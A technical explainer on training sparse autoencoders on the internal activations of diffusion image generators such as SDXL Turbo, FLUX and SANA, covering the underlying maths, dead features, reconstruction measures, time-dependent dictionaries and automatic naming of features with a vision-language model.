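# Explaining and steering diffusion image models with sparse autoencoder features

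## Diffusion image models and sparse dictionaries

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over one or more steps. In Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two families of text-to-image models with downloadable weights, a neural network removes the noise to produce a picture that fits a user's description. The network learns only from captioned pictures, so its internal numbers have no labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on those numbers. It rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, match things people can name, such as sunglasses, knitted yarn or the texture of a tiger's coat. With this dictionary, researchers can check which features were active while a picture formed, and can add or remove features to change the picture.

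### From noise to an image

Training begins by spoiling images. Take an image $x_0$, written as a long list of pixel values, and a list $\epsilon$ of the same length filled with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The noisy version at level $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) uses 1,000 levels, and under its schedule the weight on the image at the last level is about 0.006, which leaves almost pure noise. The denoiser, a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, is trained to predict the noise $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$, with the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$ as its loss. Since the formula gives $x_t$ directly for any $t$, each training example needs only one random $t$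 and one draw of noise.

Generation runs in the other direction. The sampler, which is the procedure that calls the denoiser, draws pure noise and then repeats a denoising step:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z .$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the ratio $\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, and $\sigma_t z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. Each step removes a fraction of the predicted noise and rescales what remains. Ho and colleagues ran all 1,000 steps, but later samplers skip most of them. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) used 50 steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Distillation reduces the number of steps further. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training a student model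 to imitate a slow teacher in a few steps or even one. SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of the larger model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), needs one to four steps.

At any step the noising formula can also be solved for the clean image, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

This clean-image estimate is the denoiser's current prediction of the finished picture, and it is poor early in the run. At the noisiest level, dividing by 0.006 magnifies any error in the predicted noise more than 150 times, and even a perfect denoiser could only return an average of the many pictures compatible with the noisy input. When Ho and colleagues plotted the estimate over a run, large-scale structure appeared first and details last.

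Older generators predict noise, while some newer ones predict a velocity, the direction in which the noisy image should move. Lai and colleagues treat the two as mathematically equivalent descriptions of the same process, and the difference matters little for what follows.

### Compression, text and guidance

Running a large network many times on full-resolution pixels takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained a separate network to compress images. Its encoder maps an image to a smaller grid, called the latent. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only in that latent space, and a decoder turns the final latent back into pixels. Stable Diffusion's compression network turns a 256 × 256 colour image (196,608 numbers) into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell (4,096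 numbers). This network is itself an autoencoder, but it is unrelated to SAEs, which expand activations rather than compress images. In latent diffusion models, $x_t$ stands for a noisy latent.

The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the words into a sequence of vectors. In certain layers of the denoiser, each position of the image grid computes a query vector, while each text vector supplies a key and a value. The position then receives an average of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key:

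$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V .$$

A position where an apple is forming can in this way draw mostly on the vector for "apple".

Cross-attention alone often gives images that follow the prompt only loosely, and most text-to-image models strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, replaced the condition with an empty one in a random share of training examples, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with a condition $c$ and without it. At each sampling step they ran the network both ways and combined the results:

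$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\right].$$

The bracket is the change the prompt makes to the prediction, and guidance amplifies that change. If the network predicts 0.6 for one number of the grid with the prompt and 0.4 without it, then $w = 2$ gives 1.0. Raising $w$ improves the quality of individual images but reduces the variety between them. An earlier method needed a separate classifier to get this effect. Notation differs between papers. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses a scale $s$ that equals $1+w$, so readers need to know which formula a paper uses to interpret its guidance value.

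### Where an activation sits

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer of the denoiser computes at one position of the image grid. The layers and positions depend on the architecture.

A U-Net sends the grid through a path of blocks that shrink it, a bottleneck, and a path that enlarges it again. The U-Net of SDXL Turbo has 11 blocks with cross-attention, and their names give their place: down.2.1 lies on the shrinking path, mid.0 at the bottleneck, up.0.1 on the enlarging path. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, studied four of them. Each takes in a 16 × 16 grid with a vector of 1,280 numbers at every position and adds something to each vector:

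$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \mathcal T(D^{\text{in}},c)_{ij} .$$

The added term is the block's residual update, its output minus its input.

A diffusion transformer omits the U-Net's shrinking and enlarging steps. Peebles and Xie cut the latent into square patches and turned each into a vector, called a token. A 32 × 32 latent with 2 × 2 patches gives 256 tokens, which their largest model passes through 28 blocks of the same shape, using 1,152 numbers for each token. Each token keeps its place in the picture through all the blocks, so positions correspond to parts of the image, as they do in a U-Net.

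*oboro* (2025) reports that image generators, including SDXL, used U-Nets until about 2023. Transformers have since replaced U-Nets in advanced models, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025). Research on sparse dictionaries has been slower to make this shift. Tinaz and colleagues worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Surkov and colleagues chose SDXL Turbo because it is compact, runs in few steps and divides naturally into a small number of parts, though they also trained one SAE on a FLUX transformer.

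The block, image position and denoising step therefore together identify an activation. The step is needed because the same denoiser runs at every step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval et al., 2026) treats the activations at one position as a trajectory over the run. A block with a 16 × 16 grid produces 12,800 vectors in 50 steps, and twice as many under classifier-free guidance, which runs the network at each step once with the prompt and once without.

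### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each number in such a vector is the output of one neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. This often makes it hard to interpret a neuron by collecting the images on which it is most active and looking for what they share.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Surkov and colleagues cite a standard bound, which states that at least $\exp(d\varepsilon^2/8)$ unit vectors fit into $d$ dimensions with no dot product above $\varepsilon$. For $d = 1{,}280$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the bound is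 about 1.8 million directions.

When two concepts with overlapping directions are present together, each adds a small error to the reading of the other, and with hundreds present at once these errors would make the readings unusable. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time. This is plausible for images, since a single patch shows few of the things that could appear there. On this view, the neuron is the wrong unit to study because it responds to every concept whose direction has a component along its axis, and the task is to recover the directions.

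### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE attempts this with two linear layers. Let $h$ be an activation of $d$ numbers and $n$ the number of features in the dictionary, usually several times larger than $d$. The encoder computes one activation value per feature:

$$s = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{act}})\big).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{act}}$ are learned offsets. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the survivors:

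$$h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector the feature contributes to the activation when the feature is active. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the reconstruction loss $\|h-h'\|^2$.

Earlier SAEs used a penalty in the loss instead of a TopK rule. Ideally, the penalty would be the number of non-zero values in $s$, but a count gives no useful gradient, so these SAEs used the sum of absolute values. TopK sets the number of active features directly, which Tinaz and colleagues give as a reason for preferring it. However, it gives the same $k$ to a patch of empty sky as to a crowd. Yeung and colleagues use a variant, BatchTopK, that keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so a busy input can use more features than a plain one.

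A toy dictionary shows the arithmetic. Let activations have four numbers and let the dictionary hold eight features. Suppose that feature 1 stands for fur, with direction (1, 0, 0, 0), and feature 5 for candlelight, with direction (½, ½, ½, ½). A patch that shows fur with strength 4 and candlelight with strength 2 has the activation

$$h = 4\,(1,0,0,0) + 2\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12) = (5,1,1,1).$$

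For simplicity the encoder uses the decoder directions as its weights, $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero and $b_{\text{act}}$ subtracts 1 from every score. With $k = 2$ the result is:

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with $h$ | After subtracting 1 | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fur) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
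| 5 (candlelight) | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The encoder has picked the right two features. The decoder returns 4 (1, 0, 0, 0) + 3 (½, ½, ½, ½) = (5.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which differs from $h$ by 0.5 in every coordinate. The squared error is 1, compared with a squared length of 28 for $h$. This error arises because the two directions overlap, so the fur inflates the score for candlelight. Training could remove the error for this input by subtracting 2 instead of 1 from feature 5's score, but other inputs would need different offsets, and real SAEs always leave some error.

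The same table shows why the first neuron is hard to interpret. Features 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8 all have a non-zero first entry, so any of the five can change that neuron's activation. The images that activate it most would be a mix of fur, candlelight and whatever the other three features represent.

In a real generator, the encoder runs at every image position, so each feature has a grid of activation values. Researchers lay this grid over the finished picture as a heat map to show where the feature was active.

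### Comparing images with words

To judge whether a feature means anything, researchers need a way to compare images with each other and with text. CLIP, from OpenAI, and SigLIP, from Google, each consist of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images to map each image and its caption to nearby vectors in a shared space. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well a text fits an image or how alike two images are. Researchers use this score to label features, search for them and evaluate edited images.

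Surkov and colleagues used CLIP to test whether SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. For each feature, they drew ten images at random from the 5 percent that activated it most and averaged the similarity over all pairs. In down.2.1, the average was 0.76 for features and 0.65 for neurons, compared with 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images from the same prompt. At the bottleneck, features scored only slightly higher than neurons, at 0.70 and 0.67. The score doesn't measure what the images have in common, so a feature with a precise meaning could still score low if, for example, it responds to the left edge of otherwise varied images.

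### Explaining a finished model

SAE-based explanation is post hoc, starting after the generator has been trained. The generator's weights stay frozen, and the SAE is trained on activations that the generator produces anyway.

The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, put a concept bottleneck inside the U-Net, a layer that predicts a list of human-defined concepts from the noisy image. The rest of the network computes its noise prediction from those concepts, so a user can overwrite one of them and generate the altered image. The concepts have names from the start, but somebody has to choose them and label training images with them, and the developer has to train the generator with the bottleneck in place.

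An SAE needs no labels and works on a generator that somebody else has released. However, its features are identified only by index, 0 to 5,119 in the dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues. The loss favors accurate reconstruction from few terms and doesn't require features to match human ideas. Experiments on a given feature are needed to determine whether it has a meaning and whether the generated image depends on it.

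## Training a dictionary on a frozen diffusion model

Training a dictionary requires many activations. For SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues ran the generator on 1.5 million captions from the public LAION-COCO dataset, using one denoising step per image. They recorded the residual updates of the four transformer blocks they had found to affect the image most. Each image has 256 positions, so the run yields 384 million vectors per block, which would fill about a terabyte at two bytes per number.

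They then trained a separate SAE for each block. Each SAE expands a 1,280-number activation into 5,120 features, and its two weight matrices hold about 13 million numbers. It uses the same encoder and decoder at all 256 positions, so a feature has the same decoder direction everywhere in the image. Each training update uses 4,096 vectors and ends by rescaling every decoder direction to length 1. Without the rescaling, a feature could have a small activation value but a long decoder direction, so the values of different features would not be comparable.

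TopK training has a known weakness. A feature that never ranks among the $k$ largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and has no way to improve. Surkov and colleagues count a feature as dead when it has stayed at zero for the last 10 million training vectors. They took two precautions. The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, so that each feature initially responds to its own direction, and the loss has a second term:

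$$L = \|h-h'\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|h-h'_{\text{aux}}\|^2 .$$

Here $h'_{\text{aux}}$ is a second reconstruction that uses only the 256 dead features with the highest scores. It gives those features a gradient, so training can make them useful. After training, the team found no dead features in any of its dictionaries. Tinaz and colleagues used a variant in which the dead features reconstruct only the error that the live ones leave.

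### How much of an activation the features recover

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(h-h')}{\text{Var}(h)} .$$

Perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent. If the variance of each neuron is taken around that neuron's own mean, an SAE that returned the average activation for every input would score 0. Surkov and colleagues report these values, in percent, for two dictionary sizes and three values of $k$:

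| Block | 640 features, k = 5 | 640, k = 10 | 640, k = 20 | 5,120 features, k = 5 | 5,120, k = 10 | 5,120, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 56.0 | 62.8 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| mid.0 | 43.4 | 51.5 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| up.0.0 | 44.8 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 57.2 | 64.2 | 70.6 |
| up.0.1 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 66.7 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 74.2 |

At $k = 10$, making the dictionary eight times larger adds 7 to 12 points. In the larger dictionary, raising $k$ from 10 to 20 adds 5 to 8 points. A larger dictionary has more features to name and search, while a larger $k$ means more features to read at every position of every image. Surkov and colleagues first chose $k = 10$ as a compromise, but their best dictionaries use $k = 160$. That is still only 3 percent of the features, but it is a long list for someone who wants to know what a single patch contains.

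A fixed $k$ can also produce features that don't represent image content. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Tinaz and colleagues found some that were active only in a particular corner or along one edge, whatever the picture showed. They suspect that when a patch contains fewer than $k$ meaningful concepts, the SAE activates these features to fill the remaining places and reduce its error.

Explained variance imperfectly predicts how much a reconstruction changes the image. Surkov and colleagues replaced each block's update with its reconstruction and compared the resulting images with the originals using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference that is 0 for identical images. At $k = 20$ with 5,120 features, down.2.1 had the best explained variance of the four blocks but also the largest image change, with an LPIPS of 0.22, compared with 0.11 for up.0.1. The loss weights errors in every direction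 of activation space equally, but the rest of the denoiser is more sensitive to some directions than to others. The team therefore edits images by adding decoder directions to the original activation, which keeps reconstruction error out of the edited image.

### Reusing a one-step dictionary

The SDXL Turbo dictionaries were trained only on one-step generation, where the denoiser's only image input is pure noise. Surkov and colleagues tested them without retraining on 100 images from the four-step setting and 100 from the original SDXL, which ran for 20 steps and used a finer grid of 1,024 positions per image instead of 256. Explained variance stayed high throughout both runs. The team also compared feature values at consecutive steps and found that the set of active features settled quickly.

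Two things probably help a dictionary trained on SDXL Turbo work on SDXL. SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL, so the two share an architecture and have closely related weights. A one-step model also has to produce everything from layout to texture in a single pass, so its activations may contain much of what a slower model computes over many steps.

A second pair of models gives similar evidence. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on SANA-Sprint, a one-step diffusion transformer, and used them to edit images in SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint was distilled from. They scored each edit by how much closer the edited region came to a text description. The average gain over 15 dictionaries was 0.031 in SANA-Sprint and 0.028 in SANA. The rest of the image changed more in SANA, but this also happened when they used a reference direction taken from SANA's own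 activations, so the borrowed dictionaries are probably not the main cause.

Both tests cover a student model and its teacher. They support training a dictionary on the student, which needs less compute, and using it to edit with the teacher, but they give little reason to expect a dictionary to work on an unrelated generator.

### Activations that change from step to step

The activation at each position changes as the model removes noise over many steps. Yeung and colleagues measured this change in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by comparing activations ten sampler steps apart, after putting each step on a common scale. Using the earlier activation unchanged as the prediction explained 57 percent of the later activation's variance. A linear prediction fitted to the data explained 67 percent, leaving about a third unexplained.

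Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each combination of stage (the first, middle or last of a 50-step run), block (three in total) and pass (with or without a prompt). The architecture and loss are the same as for a one-step model. With 200,000 prompts, training on one GPU took about an hour for the blocks with a 16 × 16 grid and 20 minutes for the bottleneck. The early activations were the easiest to reconstruct. In the block on the enlarging path, with a prompt and $k = 10$, explained variance was 58 percent at the first stage, 45 percent in the middle and 44 percent at the end.

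The drawback is that feature 300 of the early dictionary and feature 300 of the late one need not represent the same concept, because the dictionaries are trained separately. Tracing a concept through the denoising run therefore requires matching their features afterwards. Covering all 50 steps would also take 50 dictionaries for each block. *CASL* (2026) describes a compromise that requires less training, in which an SAE for a U-Net's bottleneck is trained at a single fixed step. The denoiser still receives the noise level, which is meant to let the SAE capture mild variation over the noisier half of the schedule.

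One approach trains a single SAE on activations from all denoising steps, without giving it the step number as an input. The same feature can then be followed across steps, but its decoder direction can't change between the early noise and the nearly finished image.

**A dictionary that knows the step.** Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, adapted a shared SAE to PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer with 28 layers. Before encoding, they adjust the activation $x$ by a scale and a shift that depend on the step:

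$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1+\text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t .$$

The denoiser already contains adjustments of this form, and training starts from their values. The loss has three additional terms. The first rewards a reconstruction that points in the same direction as the original, the second penalises differences between neighbouring steps, and the third penalises departures from a target sparsity.

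The time adjustment helped modestly on held-out data, reducing squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raising the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. When Huang and colleagues trained on a random sixteenth of the tokens in each image without the time adjustment, the similarity rose to 0.962, and adding the adjustment brought it to 0.964. The adjustment therefore mainly improves squared error, while the sampling mainly improves the direction of the reconstruction. Huang and colleagues also report faster convergence. Each training run took 320 GPU-hours (40 hours on eight A100s), compared with one GPU-hour for Tinaz and colleagues.

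Their reconstructions are close partly because the dictionaries are large and not very sparse. The largest have 73,728 features, and the results above are for a sparsity of 5 percent. If this means that 5 percent of features are active at once, the largest dictionaries use about 3,700 features per token, compared with at most 160 in the SDXL Turbo dictionaries.

**A dictionary of changes.** Yeung and colleagues treat the sequence of activations at one position as a single input. From a 50-step run they keep six steps, which gives 6 × 1,280 = 7,680 numbers. Their residualized temporal SAE, or ReSAE, leaves the first activation as it is and replaces each later one with the part that a linear prediction from the previous step misses:

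$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i) .$$

For example, a concept that appears at the third of six steps and then persists has strength (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) over time. If the prediction for each step is the previous step's value, the residuals are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). An SAE trained on the original sequence has to reproduce four non-zero entries, while one trained on the residuals has to reproduce only the entry where the concept appeared. The transformation loses no information. It changes only which errors count most in the loss, and so which features are worth learning.

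Yeung and colleagues trained ReSAE on 3.2 million of these sequences from 50,000 images. It has 3,840 features, with an average of 50 active per sequence. As intended, the features became tied to particular moments. The team measured how strongly each feature acts at each of the five transitions between the six steps. In ReSAE, 64 percent of features had at least three fifths of their activity at one transition, compared with 4 percent in an SAE trained on the original sequences.

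To test whether this timing information is usable, they switched the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. They then used a simple linear classifier to predict the step from the change in feature values, a task where random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

| Dictionary | Explained variance of activations | Explained variance of residuals | Switch located, all features | Switch located, five features |
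|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per step, trained on residuals | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Shared across steps | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Whole sequences, original activations | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| ReSAE | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The per-step dictionaries do best when the classifier uses every feature, but they have a built-in advantage because each feature belongs to one step, so an active feature reveals the time. ReSAE comes close to them when the classifier uses only five features, and it can also track a feature through the run, but it reconstructs the activations less accurately.

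Yeung and colleagues repeated the test on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from a class label, comparing ReSAE with a TIDE-style SAE. A classifier using five features located a label switch 62 percent of the time with ReSAE and 54 percent with the TIDE-style SAE, compared with 33 percent by chance. Part of ReSAE's lead came from the overall size of the change in feature values. When the team removed that cue, the two performed equally well with five features, but ReSAE kept its lead when the classifier used all the features.

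ReSAE has no clear advantage for editing images. Yeung and colleagues found that most differences in steering between the designs were within the margin of error. A shared or one-step dictionary is simpler to build, so it is a reasonable starting point for editing. ReSAE is useful for studying when something enters an image, but the evidence for this so far comes from one layer in each of two models.

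### FLUX and its dead features

The SDXL Turbo recipe needed changes before it worked on a large transformer. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied TopK SAEs to FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter model that can generate an image in one step. They mostly used layer 18, about halfway through the network, and trained on the full activation after the layer rather than the layer's update.

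In the first attempts, more than 99 percent of the features died, with or without the auxiliary loss. Fewer than 1,000 remained, yet explained variance could exceed 60 percent. This happened because a few dozen directions accounted for most of the variance in FLUX's activations, so an SAE could lower its loss by reconstructing only those directions.

To fix this, the team whitened the activations before training. Whitening rotates them so that their components are uncorrelated, then rescales each component to the same variance. If one component has 100 times the standard deviation of another, an error of the same relative size adds 10,000 times as much to the original loss, but the same amount after whitening. With whitening, fewer than 30 percent of features died. Rescaling without the rotation worked about as well. As with ReSAE, changing which errors count in the loss changed the dictionary.

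FLUX's transformer and text encoder together take up 48 gigabytes of memory, so the team compressed weights to four bits to fit training onto its hardware. The team also generated images at only 256 × 256 pixels and trained each SAE on 30 million activations, less than a tenth of the number Surkov and colleagues used per block.

Shabalin and colleagues also tried Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), a method that other researchers had developed for language models and that takes less compute to build a dictionary. ITDA has no trained encoder and builds its dictionary directly from the data. For each new activation, it searches for a combination of a few existing entries that reproduces the activation. If the remaining error is above a chosen threshold, ITDA adds the activation itself to the dictionary. Building a dictionary this way can take minutes, and every entry can be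 traced to a specific image patch. However, reading an activation takes more compute than with an SAE, because ITDA must run the search again while an SAE needs only one matrix multiplication.

On layer 18, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size. In an automated test, a vision-language model described features and then judged the descriptions. The two methods scored similarly, and both scored higher than individual neurons. On inspection, however, ITDA entries tended to represent general properties such as colors, textures and regions, while SAE features more often matched objects such as hats and faces. The SAE features also covered more of the relevant area in the picture. For someone who wants to add or remove an object, the SAE is probably worth the extra training.

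### What 150 dictionaries have in common

Explained variance may be a poor target, since the FLUX result shows that a dictionary can score well even when nearly every feature is dead. Xu and colleagues examined this systematically by training 150 SAEs, one for every combination of two models, five layers, three SAE families and five ways of preparing the input. The models are SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, both one-step transformers with 0.6 billion parameters. Every dictionary has 18,432 features for 1,152-dimensional activations.

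The three families are TopK with $k = 64$, the older penalty-based type known as L1, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero. The team either left the input activations unchanged, rescaled them in one of two ways, or centered them by starting the SAE's offset at their mean or geometric median instead of at zero.

Alongside explained variance, Xu and colleagues recorded two other measures. Utilization is the share of features that were active at least once in the last 256,000 training tokens. Coverage is the share of a random sample of 184 features that were active in at least 64 of 1,000 test images, which is enough to show what a feature responds to. A selection of their results:

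| Model and layer | Family | Centering | Explained variance | Utilization | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro, layer 2 | TopK | none | 0.9997 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 2 | TopK | none | 0.9956 | 17.7% | 12.0% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 2 | TopK | geometric median | 0.9958 | 97.9% | 47.3% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 14 | L1 | none | 0.9393 | 19.9% | 16.8% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 14 | L1 | mean | 0.9456 | 85.7% | 66.3% |
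| SANA-Sprint, layer 14 | JumpReLU | none | 0.9668 | 12.3% | 14.7% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 14 | JumpReLU | mean | 0.9676 | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 26 | TopK | mean | 0.8537 | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The dictionary in the first row reconstructs its activations almost perfectly with about 280 of its 18,432 features, but only one of the 184 sampled features was active in enough images to interpret. The second and third rows have nearly the same explained variance, but the centered dictionary uses more than five times as many features. Xu and colleagues also compared layer 26 with layer 2 in 30 otherwise matched pairs, and the deeper layer had lower explained variance and higher utilization in every pair.

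Part of the explanation may be that they calculate explained variance by pooling all 1,152 channels, so constant differences between channels count as variation. Suppose an activation has two channels, one always near 100 and the other always near 0, each with random fluctuations of variance 1. The pooled variance is about 2,501. An SAE that returned (100, 0) for every input would leave an error variance of 1 and score 0.9996, although it captured none of the differences between images. If the early layers contain large constant offsets, a score of 0.9997 is weaker evidence that the SAE reconstructs those differences well.

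Such offsets would also explain why centering works. Without centering, the offset dominates every feature's score, so features that point along it are active on almost every input, and those that point away from it may never be active. Centering removes the offset at the start, and it raised utilization in every matched comparison.

Centered TopK dictionaries were the most fully used, with a median utilization of about 99 percent and coverage above 70 percent. No JumpReLU dictionary used more than 24 percent of its features. However, the comparison between families isn't quite even, because only TopK had an auxiliary loss to revive dead features. The number of active features also varied in the L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries, reaching 226 per token for JumpReLU, while TopK was fixed at 64. Each of the 150 results comes from a single training run.

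Unused features leave users with fewer to choose from. When Xu and colleagues searched their dictionaries for features that fit a text description, the three dictionaries with the fewest usable features gave the weakest edits. Beyond a certain point, more features did not reliably help. Anyone training a new dictionary should report utilization alongside explained variance. Centering the activations is a simple first step toward raising utilization.

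### The age of the models

Most of this work studies old generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DiT-XL/2 date from 2022, SDXL, SDXL Turbo and PixArt-α from 2023, and FLUX.1, SANA and Nitro-1-PixArt from 2024. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) covers Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which also first appeared in 2024. It uses transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input through a sparse set of features, with 32 active at a time.

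The newest model in these studies is SANA-Sprint, from 2025, and the rest are older. Researchers need downloadable weights, and recording hundreds of millions of activations takes less compute on a small model, so they tend to use older, smaller generators. SANA-Sprint has a twentieth of FLUX.1's parameters, so none of these dictionaries was trained on a model that is both large and less than two years old.

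## Naming the features, and what it costs

A newly trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions. To read or edit images with it, a user has to find out what each direction represents. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, calls this the feature-to-concept task. The reverse task, concept-to-feature, starts from a word such as "horse" and searches for the features that represent it.

The simplest way to name a feature is to look at the images that activate it most and note what they share. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this by hand for selected features of image encoders, using dictionaries of 24,576 features. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 410 hours to name one whole dictionary, so the full task calls for an automatic method.

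### Captions from a vision-language model

Surkov and colleagues gave the job to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes both images and text. They generated images from 50,000 random captions with one-step SDXL Turbo, recorded each feature's activation values, and averaged them over the image grid. For each feature they then assembled three groups of images:

- five images in which the feature was inactive, for comparison
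- a row of images with rising activation, from about 10 percent of the feature's maximum to about 90 percent
- the five images with the highest activation

The images in the last two groups come with masked copies, in which white covers the regions where the feature was weak or inactive. The masks help separate concepts that often appear together. A feature for glasses, for example, is mostly active on portraits, so without masks "faces" would fit those images just as well. The inactive images help rule out whatever is common to the whole collection, and the row shows whether the supposed concept fades as the activation falls.

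The prompt specifies up to 400 words of reasoning, followed by a caption of at most 15 words. The caption for feature 9 is "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", and the one for feature 5,119 is "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". Other captions are too broad to be very useful, such as "Handling or manipulating various objects" for feature 5,115.

All of these captions come from one block, down.2.1. Surkov and colleagues found the captions for the other three blocks unsatisfactory, which they attributed to the features' subtler effects on the image. That leaves 15,360 of the 20,480 features in the four dictionaries without a caption. Many of these features still made sense to people. At the bottleneck, one feature was active on the left part of animal faces and another along the left border of the main object. In up.0.0, they found features for collars, the buttons on a suit and an animal's lower jaw.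 Names like these depend on where something is within an object, and vision-language models are often poor at spatial reasoning.

### Testing the captions

A plausible caption can still be wrong, so Surkov and colleagues tested the down.2.1 captions in several ways. The CLIP comparison between features and neurons measured specificity, which is whether the images that activate a feature have something in common. The features' average of 0.76 was also higher than the 0.66 for the 50 leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

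To test the captions, the team compared each one with images from the 5 percent that activated its feature most. The average CLIP similarity was 0.21. Scores between text and images run much lower than scores between two images, so 0.21 is best judged against other text-image scores. Random images scored 0.12, and an image that the team generated from the caption scored 0.25. The captions therefore scored about 70 percent of the way from a random match to a near-ideal one. The test is somewhat generous, since GPT-4o wrote the captions after seeing some of the most strongly activating images.

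The causal test avoids this problem. Surkov and colleagues ran the generator with an empty prompt and replaced the block's whole update with a single feature:

$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \gamma\,k\,\mu\,f .$$

Here $f$ is the feature's decoder direction, $\mu$ its average value when active, and $\gamma$ the strength, which they set to 1. The factor $k$, the number of features normally active, makes up for the contributions of the features they had switched off. The resulting images scored 0.19 against the captions, almost as high as the images that activate the feature naturally. GPT-4o had never seen these generated images, so their score is better evidence that the captions describe what the features do.

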